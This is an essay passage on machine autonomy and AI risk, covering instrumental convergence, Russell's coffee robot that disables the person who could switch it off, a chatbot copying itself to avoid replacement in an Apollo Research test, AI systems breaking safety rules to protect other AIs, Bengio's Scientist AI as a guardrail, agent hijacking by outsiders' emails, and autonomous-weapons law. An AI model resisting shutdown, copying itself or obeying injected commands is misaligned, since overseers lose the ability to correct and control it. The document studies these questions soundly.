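Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a related argument in 2019 in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. Intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors dominate one another, so people assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.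 LeCun and Zador suspected that seeking dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal.
2. That ability does not supply the goal.
3. Animals have goals such as survival and dominance because natural selection built them in as instincts.
4. Machines did not evolve, so they have no such instincts unless people build them in.
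5. An intelligent machine will therefore pursue only the goals that people give it.
6. It will therefore not try to take over unless somebody tells it to.

The claim about instincts looks weaker than it did in 2019. Large language models learn by predicting text written by people, who did evolve. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives this way, which could explain some misbehaviour that does not serve the user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. If this hypothesis is right, a machine can acquire something like an instinct that nobody decided to give it.

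The bigger problem is the inference from the fifth line to the last. The best-known writers on AI risk argue against it, though they accept most of the earlier lines.

### Any goal with any amount of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the public debate, also held that intelligence does not supply goals. He had stated this in 2012 as the *orthogonality thesis*, which Armstrong quotes in *General Purpose Intelligence* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (whatever an agent ultimately aims at). The agent researcher Virdhagriswaran had also used the word "orthogonal", but for the relation between reasoning and executing autonomously, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about an agent's goals and has no bearing on whether it waits for orders.

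Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. He therefore excludes such goals and defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal.

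Armstrong mainly argues that anyone who denies this must defend very strong claims, including that there is some goal no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society with unlimited resources spent a million years trying to build one. He also points to a classical design for a rational agent, in which a utility function scores outcomes and the rest of the program plans for the highest expected score. An engineer could replace the scores without changing the planning. For other designs, he relies instead on the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If a human has ever had some goal, he argues, then people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal.

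Armstrong was arguing against the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to behave morally. Hooker and Kim's ethical machine is a related idea, although they require more of it than intelligence. Armstrong observes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. His arguments show at most that such a bomb is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one. He says they matter to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

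So Bostrom could accept everything Etzioni said about calculators. The machine Bostrom feared did not need to invent a goal, because a goal from its makers would be enough. Within days of Etzioni's article, a reader commenting on SeekingEternity's *[link] Etzioni* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that an autonomous AI need not create its own final goals, since the will that people give it is "perfectly adequate to screw us over". When Etzioni later published a survey of AI researchers' opinions, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* criticized him for still not addressing the reason for the impact of Bostrom's book.

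### The coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a goal somebody set could lead to harm nobody ordered, and Bostrom developed the argument four years later. Some things are useful for almost any goal, including staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's present goal. An agent that reasons well enough should notice this and pursue them as *instrumental goals*, which are means to its other goals.

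Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrated instrumental convergence with a small example in a 2019 Facebook argument with LeCun and Zador. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what follows, and the rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. The robot also has a button that switches off the person.

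Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it delivers, and pressing the button costs nothing. The robot's two options have these expected values:

- Go straight for the coffee: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- Press the button, then go: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot presses the button, even though nobody has given it an instinct for survival or any dislike of people. If the chance of a switch-off is *p*, not pressing is worth 1 − *p* and pressing is worth 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is greater than zero.

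Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button brings a 5% chance that somebody else stops the robot, pressing is worth only 0.95, so the robot leaves the button alone. This is a good reason for a weak robot not to press it, but it would no longer apply if the robot became strong enough to reduce the risk of retaliation below 1%. Zador also compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

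LeCun replied that designers would add a safeguard to the objective, just as car makers fit brakes. Suppose they take away 10 points for pressing the button. Pressing it is then worth −9, so the robot would never press it to protect a one-point coffee. That safeguard works for the button, but suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that the person can't reach the switch. If the designers did not think of the door, locking it carries no penalty, and the robot again compares 1 point for locking it with 0.99 for leaving it unlocked. In the same exchange, Richard Mallah made the general point that there are too many caveats for anyone to write them all into an objective.

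LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if the order is for a single cup, but a standing order to keep the office supplied makes the problem worse, because the task never ends and the robot always has a reason to avoid being turned off.

The robot's only final goal is still the one it was given, so it has not become autonomous in Etzioni's sense. It has become more independent of command in another way, because the person who wanted the coffee can no longer stop it. In this case, independence does depend on reasoning, although only for a machine that already has a goal and the means to act on it. A robot vacuum cleaner that has no representation of its off switch, or of the people who might use it, cannot work out that being switched off would stop it from cleaning.

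### Does anything really behave like this?

Russell's mathematical result describes the best possible solution to a problem he made up. People interpret the evidence on whether real systems come close to that solution very differently. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers told it they were going to replace it. He concluded that it really did not want to be shut down.

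Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares Hinton's story with transcripts of a test by Apollo Research, although Hinton cited an Anthropic document as his source. The researchers told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company no longer shared that aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell them to.

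That conclusion misses part of Hinton's argument. He told the magazine that an agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve whatever goals people gave it. In the test, people supplied the goal but nobody ordered the copying, which is the pattern Omohundro described. The test is still weak evidence for him, because an email that explains how to escape comes close to suggesting it. (The essay appeared in April 2026, before that summer's incidents with deployed agents.)

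Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that intelligent beings do not work this way. Someone asked to get coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody stops her. This is a fair objection to the claim that *any* intelligent agent would do so. But the person fetching coffee also wants to keep her friends, stay out of prison and get home on time, while Russell's robot has only the goal of fetching coffee. How much the example matters depends on whether real machines will have something that limits their behavior as those other wants limit hers.

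Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose simulated robots gave themselves orders, objected from the other side. He thinks a machine would care about its survival only if it had to keep a precarious body going, and that it would then put survival before its owner's tasks. Such a robot might ask to postpone a job that could overheat it. He is probably right that current language models are nothing like this, and Hinton went too far when he said that they "want to survive like we do". But the coffee robot avoids being switched off without caring about survival, because it calculates that it could not get the coffee if it were off.

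### What LeCun and Russell disagreed about

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who moderated the Facebook argument, tried to identify the remaining disagreement. Nobody there thought that intelligence by itself brings a desire for power. LeCun said he understood the point about instrumental goals, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards.

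LeCun and Russell disagreed about the people who design machines as much as about the machines. LeCun thought that designers would make mistakes, as the makers of early jetliners did, and fix them. He expected this to be easier than correcting people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas societies have to rely on education and laws. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

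Both of them could be right about Facebook, which chose a bad objective and was able to replace it. But correction has to come in time, as Wiener had warned, and the coffee robot's first move is to prevent it. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. If Bengio was right, they disagreed partly about how much risk to accept, which better evidence about machines would not have settled.

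In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that nearly all takeover scenarios rest on the unstated assumption that AI systems will be agents with unitary goals, "just like us". LeCun and Russell both took this for granted in the coffee example. Armstrong makes the assumption openly when he writes that an AI must have goals before anyone can ask how they relate to its intelligence. A calculator has no goals in the relevant sense, which leaves open the possibility that a machine could reason extremely well without having any.

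### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool that only advises. His model was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but does not drive the car. A tool and an agent might calculate the best action in exactly the same way, but the agent then carries it out, while the tool shows the user its answer, the likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, and thought it had neglected this possibility.

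Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group's co-founder, replied that advice is not safe just because a person has to act on it, since the person may be unable to evaluate it. A driver can judge a route because everyone knows what matters about a route. But a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps and side effects that the user would never think to ask about. To pick out the ones worth mentioning, the tool would need a good model of what people care about, and giving a machine that model is much of the difficulty in making a safe agent.

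One reader in the SeekingEternity discussion raised a different objection, that a tool AI is a single loop of code away from being an agent. Someone only has to ask it what to do next, do it, report the result, and repeat. Another reader replied that this hardly shows Etzioni was wrong to distinguish intelligence from autonomy, and that anyone who thinks the two are inseparable would have to argue for it much more rigorously. That seems right. A parked car is different from a moving one, even though it takes only a turn of the key to start it. But because a tool is so easy to turn into an agent, its safety depends on everyone who has access to it.

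The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would before long turn AI tools into agents, both to compete and to get better performance. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that does not wait, so firms have a reason to remove the person. A system that chooses for itself which data to examine, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try should also learn more than one that works through whatever people give it. These choices are actions, so an engineer who wants a more intelligent system has a reason to make it more of an agent.

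The argument from competition has held up well, since the leading AI companies now openly aim to build general-purpose agents. The argument from performance proves less than it seems to. The Logic Theorist chose which subproblem to try next, but it never began a proof without being told to. Freedom to direct its own calculations is a kind of executive autonomy, and a machine could have a great deal of it and still do nothing between questions.

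### Bengio's Scientist AI

By 2025 Bengio was much more worried than he had been in his earlier Facebook comments, and he revived the idea of a machine that only advises. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how goal-directed it is, and its *affordances*, the actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

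One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on AI systems that act. If an agent proposed installing a software patch on a company's servers, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the patch if the risk exceeded a limit set by people.

A machine that only predicts could still influence the world. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote, so a system trained to be right might learn to make forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict, which would amount to pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that does not depend on interacting with the real world. They would also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect.

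Another danger is that a model trained on human writing will produce what a person would write, whether or not it is true. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes marking verified facts in the training data differently from what people have merely claimed, so that a user could ask what is true instead of what somebody would write. He compares the ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

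LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the idea, has since produced a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It argues that a predictor trained in this way can honestly predict agents and their actions without being an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. The guarantees cover goals that might arise inside the predictor, but they do not stop anyone from using it as part of an agent. The 2025 paper had already explained how someone could do that by repeatedly asking the system how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and feeding it the results. The LessWrong reader had described much the same method in 2014.

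Bengio himself now intends to build an agent from the predictor. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the same mathematics could produce an agent that kept the guarantees. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the most capable systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bovell, introducing another interview with Bengio, describes the work as still in the research phase.

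The change of plan gives Branwen's argument some support, since even the leading advocate of AI without agency now wants an agent as well. Bengio described the pressure behind this in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good with AI, and that competition pushes them towards ever more powerful systems. A working predictor would still be very strong evidence that a machine can reason about almost anything, including other agents' goals, without having goals of its own, though we would not know how long its owners would be content with predictions.

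### Could reason change a final goal?

LeCun, Russell and Bostrom all discuss machines whose final goals come from people. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that a general AI, one that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself as people do, may well change the final goal it was given. It would then be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, not just the engineers'. He claims only that nobody can rule this out, not that anyone could build such a machine today.

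The standard reply, which he attributes to Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others, is that no rational agent would change its own goal. If the coffee robot could rewrite itself to care about tea, it would predict that its future self would fetch less coffee. It judges everything by how much coffee results, so it would decline the change and treat keeping its present goal as an instrumental goal.

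The reply correctly shows that an agent will not *choose* a new final goal if it judges the choice by the old one, but people's aims often change without any such choice. A law student who wants above all to be rich would refuse a pill that made her content with a teacher's salary. Over the next twenty years, though, she may want a rich person's life less and less as she learns more about it, and end up happy as a teacher without ever having weighed up the change and approved it.

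A defender of the standard view could say that her final goal was always happiness and that she only changed her mind about the means. But if every change of aim counts as a discovery about means, the claim that final goals never change cannot be wrong, and it cannot be used to predict anything about machines. A better reply is that people are badly protected against such drift and that a machine need not be. An engineer who kept the utility function in a separate component could lock it, but a neural network may have no such component, so it is less clear what one would lock.

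Totschnig's view is also compatible with Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong says his thesis is about which agents could exist, not whether an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. A brilliant machine devoted to coffee might be possible even if most machines would lose interest in coffee as they became brilliant. Totschnig does not assume that their new goals would be better. He ends by asking what law such machines would give themselves, and how confident anyone could be that it would include respect for human beings.

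If a machine did change its goal, would the new one be its own? It might come from a fault in memory, in which case the machine would be no more self-governing than before. The philosopher Michael Wheeler looks for the missing conditions in his chapter *Autonomy* for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He starts from Margaret Boden's three measures of how far an agent controls its own behaviour:

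- how far its own past experience, and not just its initial programming, has shaped the mechanisms that direct it
- how far those mechanisms organised themselves, as a flock of birds forms without a leader when each bird follows a few simple rules about its neighbours
- how far the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them

Each measure comes in degrees, so Wheeler treats them as axes of a space in which every agent has a position. Only one of the three, the ability to reflect, clearly requires reasoning. He thinks a machine could score highly on all three and still lack the full autonomy of the machines in frightening stories, because a fully autonomous agent must also form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. He admits it is hard to say what makes a plan the agent's own, and leaves open whether the agent would have to be conscious.

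Wheeler suggests how a machine might revise such a plan. Philosophers often say that a person's life is governed by a set of "pro-attitudes", roughly the values, desires and beliefs that she endorses. Some neuroscientists have recently proposed that the brain updates this set by Bayesian inference, which adjusts the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. AI researchers have used Bayesian methods for decades, so on this account a machine could in principle revise its values in the same way.

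The suggestion works better for beliefs than for values. The coffee robot could learn from evidence that its owner no longer likes coffee, or that coffee is keeping her awake. But if the robot judges what matters only by coffee, it is much harder to see how evidence could teach it that coffee does not matter. The law student's wish for money could conflict with her other concerns, such as friends she never saw. A machine with a single goal has no other concerns, so it may need several goals before reasoning can give it grounds to abandon any of them.

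Wheeler starts from the intuition that a machine threatens us in the way the stories describe only if it is fully autonomous. The coffee robot casts doubt on this. It has no life-plan and has never revised a value, and it is dangerous because it pursues someone else's order so thoroughly. A machine with a life-plan might be less dangerous in that respect, since it could decide that the coffee was not worth it.

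## Independence from a human operator: control scales, weapons and law, 1978 to 2026

The coffee robot became dangerous when its owner could no longer stop it. Engineers who build remotely controlled machines have studied this independence from a human operator for decades, mostly without asking where a machine's goals come from.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Such an arm sometimes has to correct a movement faster than a picture can reach the operator and an order can come back, so the machine has to make some decisions itself. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people then tended to think that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels instead. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types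 and levels of human interaction with automation*, later gave the scale its best-known wording, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
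7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale ranks who decides, who may object and who finds out afterwards, and a computer can be at almost any level whether it reasons well or badly. An office sprinkler has a small glass bulb that bursts in the heat of a fire and lets the water out. It asks nobody's permission, so it belongs at level 10, or would if a glass bulb decided anything. A program that compares a patient's scan with thousands of past cases and recommends one treatment to a doctor is only at level 4. (Recent scales for AI agents rank the user's role in a similar way.)

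### Managing without help and being left alone

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue that no single scale can measure autonomy, because the word has two everyday meanings. One is *self-sufficiency*, the ability to take care of oneself, as in a person who can live independently. The other is *self-directedness*, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region, and machines can have one without the other.

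NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed. A mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team managed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. Even when a machine is highly capable and has freedom to match, the people working with it may not know what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

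Self-sufficiency is more closely related to reasoning than self-directedness is, but a machine can be self-sufficient with hardly any reasoning if its task is narrow enough. Bradshaw and colleagues say that a thermostat works admirably without help indoors, though a typical one would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Better reasoning can help a machine cope with more kinds of surroundings, but an engineer can also help it remain self-sufficient by keeping its surroundings from changing. Self-directedness depends on people, because only they decide how much authority to give a machine.

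The two terms do not cover everything people mean by autonomy. Michael Luck holds that an autonomous agent generates its own goals, and Bradshaw and colleagues classify this as a belief in self-sufficiency. That seems wrong, since on his view such an agent may still need help. Where an agent's goals come from seems to be separate from both terms.

Bradshaw and colleagues also wanted designers to stop ranking machines by level. They were supporting a Defense Science Board task force that had advised the US Defense Department to stop debating definitions of levels. The task force's main reason was that a mission consists of many changing functions, and people and computers can divide each one differently. In the same minute, a survey drone might hold its height by itself, propose a route for its pilot to approve, and leave her to choose what to photograph, so no single level would describe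 it.

This is a good objection to rating a whole machine, but Sheridan's levels were meant for one decision at a time, and the task force said that people often misread the scale as rating whole machines. Parasuraman and colleagues rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Bradshaw and colleagues also complain that levels give designers too little guidance, which is less fair, because Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as a design guide. The more serious criticism from Bradshaw and colleagues is that levels encourage designers to divide work between people and machines when they should also be asking how the two can work together.

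### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted by the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki. The definition concentrates on two functions: selecting targets and engaging them, which means using force against them. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said the most important thing is that people can rely on such a weapon to perform these functions.

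A navy can lay a mine on the floor of a shipping channel that explodes when it senses the magnetic field of a large steel hull. Nobody approves the explosion or knows beforehand which ship it will hit. The mine fits the definition if a tripped sensor counts as selecting a target. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts trigger-operated mines as autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon avoids the question by excluding mines from the directive by name. More elaborate weapons work on much the same principle. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that their sensors collect data, which algorithms compare with stored target profiles.

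Suppose a program combines satellite pictures, intercepted calls and patrol reports, works out which of four hundred buildings is probably the enemy's headquarters, and gives its reasons to an officer, who decides whether to order a strike. The program reasons far better than the mine, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer selects the target and somebody else attacks it.

That conclusion depends on whether the officer really decides. If she has ten seconds for each building and always agrees, the program is effectively selecting the targets. The definition does not specify how much thought her approval requires.

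Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz sorted out much of the confusion in their 2015 paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They found that people use "autonomy" for three different things:

- the human's role: whether a person is in, on or out of the loop
- the machine's complexity: writers often call simple mechanical devices "automatic" and rule-based ones "automated", and keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves
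- the task that people have handed over

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanisms that run without a person once set, but the mine kills people. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous means little without naming the task. Their definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a human has decided to engage those specific targets, regardless of the weapon's complexity.

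### Keeping the word for machines that think

The UK Ministry of Defence set a much higher standard in doctrine published in 2017, under which a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". For example, a commander could tell such a machine to keep a bridge open and leave it to work out what that involved. Under this definition, the ministry could say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The House of Lords' committee on AI complained in 2018 that the definition did not match those of other governments.

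In *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), the National Academies expect an autonomous system to form several courses of action and choose one. According to Surf Wiki, Heather Roff, who writes on law and weapons, expects such a system to learn and adapt as well as make firing decisions. In a briefing paper for the UN talks, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman understands autonomy as self-directed action under military discipline, which is closer to Kant's concept than to the Pentagon's. A soldier ordered to spare civilians must interpret that rule in the situation she faces, and Suchman argues that rules in AI do not work like this.

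Other writers connect autonomy with moral responsibility. The United States said at the UN talks that machines are not moral agents and that people remain responsible when they use them. If a weapon had to be morally responsible to count as autonomous, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover any weapon that anyone knows how to build.

The choice of definition can matter more than the strictness of the ban. A ban using the Pentagon's definition would cover a drone that searches forty square kilometres for any tank of a certain model and attacks the first one it finds. A ban using the British definition would let an army keep the drone, because it lacks the understanding that definition requires. A US Senate bill is broader, covering weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage targets". Because of the "or", the officer's program might qualify if a court treated it as part of a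 weapon system, since it identifies targets.

Differing definitions also help explain why informed people disagree about whether such weapons exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as using sensors and computer algorithms to identify targets independently, and says they are not yet in widespread development. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* says that some autonomous weapons have existed for years. The campaigners' definition requires only that a weapon select targets and apply force based on sensor data, which much older technology can do.

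### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a text that could become the basis for new rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these steps. A weapon could still qualify if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, so a weapon with a standing order to attack any radar of a certain make could be autonomous.

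The experts agreed on a revised version in September 2026, as paragraph 25 of their final report. The Greek news site InfoCom reports in *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that it describes one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and use force against a target without human intervention. The paragraph does not specify how intelligent the weapon must be. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

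The experts argued about whether the definition should exclude weapons whose users have already chosen the target. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Germany's delegate reported a worry that excluding fire-and-forget weapons could make the definition too narrow. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because the operator's original judgment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. A missile fired at a column of army trucks may arrive after a line of buses has taken their place.

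Bangladesh wanted the exception to cover "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose every target in the group. The chair preferred "specific group of targets". Before the experts adopted the report, he explained in another United Nations session that this meant a grouping the attackers had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a category and it selects which members to attack. He also said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

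Most definitions of autonomy are less precise than this about which commands count. A weapon ordered to attack columns in general has to select one itself, which it doesn't do when an operator has specified the column. Sari (2026), in a working paper from the University of Exeter, argues that the whole definition should rest on this division of labour between operator and system. He says that even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, people have done some of the identifying and selecting by limiting what it may attack. That seems right, though it makes autonomy a matter of degree, and a treaty needs a definite threshold.

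States also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea suggested limiting the definition to weapons that use lethal force. Panama had earlier objected to a proposal to cover only weapons that kill, because the law of war also protects people from injury and protects civilian property. The December draft had already included weapons that injure people or only destroy objects, and the chair told the experts to read the matching part of paragraph 25 together with the main definition.

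The report also requires human control and judgment, though Türkiye stated for the record that it did not take this to mean constant direct control of a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the terms most directly concerned with how a weapon reaches its decisions. But the chair later told the preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that users must still be able to understand a weapon's expected effects.

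On 21 November 2026 the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. At the end of 2026 the talks had produced a working definition but no treaty. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons.

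### Autonomy and inference in AI law

Laws that regulate AI in general need a definition that covers more than weapons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introduction describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and connects inference with learning, reasoning or modelling.

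The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same words in its 2023 revised definition, but it puts inference in the main definition and adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. This arrangement is clearer because it defines AI by inference and treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

Under either definition, acting alone is not enough. The EU Act's introduction excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so an ordinary thermostat is not an AI system, however long it runs unattended. The magnetic mine would not be one either, while the officer's program almost certainly would. (The Act would not regulate that program anyway, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.)

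In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission linked autonomy and inference again, arguing that a system's capacity to infer is key to its autonomy. This works only because the Commission sets a very low standard for autonomy. A system that waits for a person to enter its input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody exactly specified, so the Logic Theorist would qualify whenever it found a proof.

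The OECD's original 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The 2023 version drops "human-defined" and allows objectives to be explicit or implicit, since a system can learn objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down.

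## Language models: reasoning on request and acting in a loop, 2020 to 2026

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and people used it by typing a passage for the model to continue. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, and software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete, and the model does not run again until another request arrives. Used this way, the model cannot send an email, even if its answer says it has.

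Newer models reason much better, partly because their developers train them to write out intermediate steps before answering. But even a model that works on a problem for an hour produces only text, so a person or another system has to act on it.

### How a loop turns answers into actions

An *agent loop* is software that acts on the model's text and reports back to it. A typical one works like this:

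1. The software sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next action in a set format, such as the name of a tool and what to give it.
3. The software runs the tool, which might search the web, edit a file or send an email.
4. The software adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when the software reaches a limit on time or money.

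Programmers can hand over these decisions in stages. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five, with a line of example code for each. (The lead author is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, not Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.) At the lowest stage, the program prints the model's answer. At the second, the answer determines which of two paths the program takes, such as sending a complaint to billing or to repairs. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue. At the highest stage, the model writes new code and the program runs it. The example code doesn't test how well the model reasons, so a programmer could put a poor model at a higher stage than an excellent one.

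Researchers worked out most of this design in 2022 and 2023. According to Ferreira, ReAct alternated between reasoning and using tools, so that each result could change the plan. Toolformer learned to use tools during training. Reflexion critiqued its failed attempts and used each critique in the next attempt, without changing the underlying model. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, set its own next tasks and saved the programs it wrote so that it could reuse them.

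A model keeps nothing between requests, so the loop also has to supply its memory, usually by saving notes and putting them back into the text. A timer can start the loop, and Ferreira distinguishes two ways of using one. If a fixed email goes out whenever the clock reaches six, then whether, when and how to act were all decided in advance, and the behaviour is merely triggered. If the timer only starts the agent every hour to consider whether anything needs doing, none of these was decided in advance, and Ferreira calls what the agent then decides to do proactive. Both agents are following a standing order, since somebody set the timer, but the hourly check leaves much more to the agent's reasoning.

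A loop also makes it harder to tell who is commanding the agent, because its user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text. Ferreira counts a message as an instruction only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. A stranger who emails to demand an urgent transfer has no such authority, so the agent should treat the email as evidence of a scam, though not every agent will. Mitchell and colleagues describe "hijacking", in which the agent is still acting on external command, but the command comes from an outsider who tells it to hand over confidential information.

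### The same model in four wrappings

Suppose the treasurer of a small theatre has to close its accounts every month. The job takes twenty steps, which include downloading the bank statement, matching payments to invoices, asking for missing receipts, paying four suppliers and sending the trustees a summary. She can use the same model in four ways:

1. The model writes out instructions for the twenty steps, and she carries them out herself.
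2. A loop carries out the steps, but stops before each one until she approves it.
3. She approves the plan once, and the loop then carries out all twenty steps.
4. A timer starts the loop at six in the morning on the first of the month. Nobody approves anything, and she finds the summary in her inbox when she gets up.

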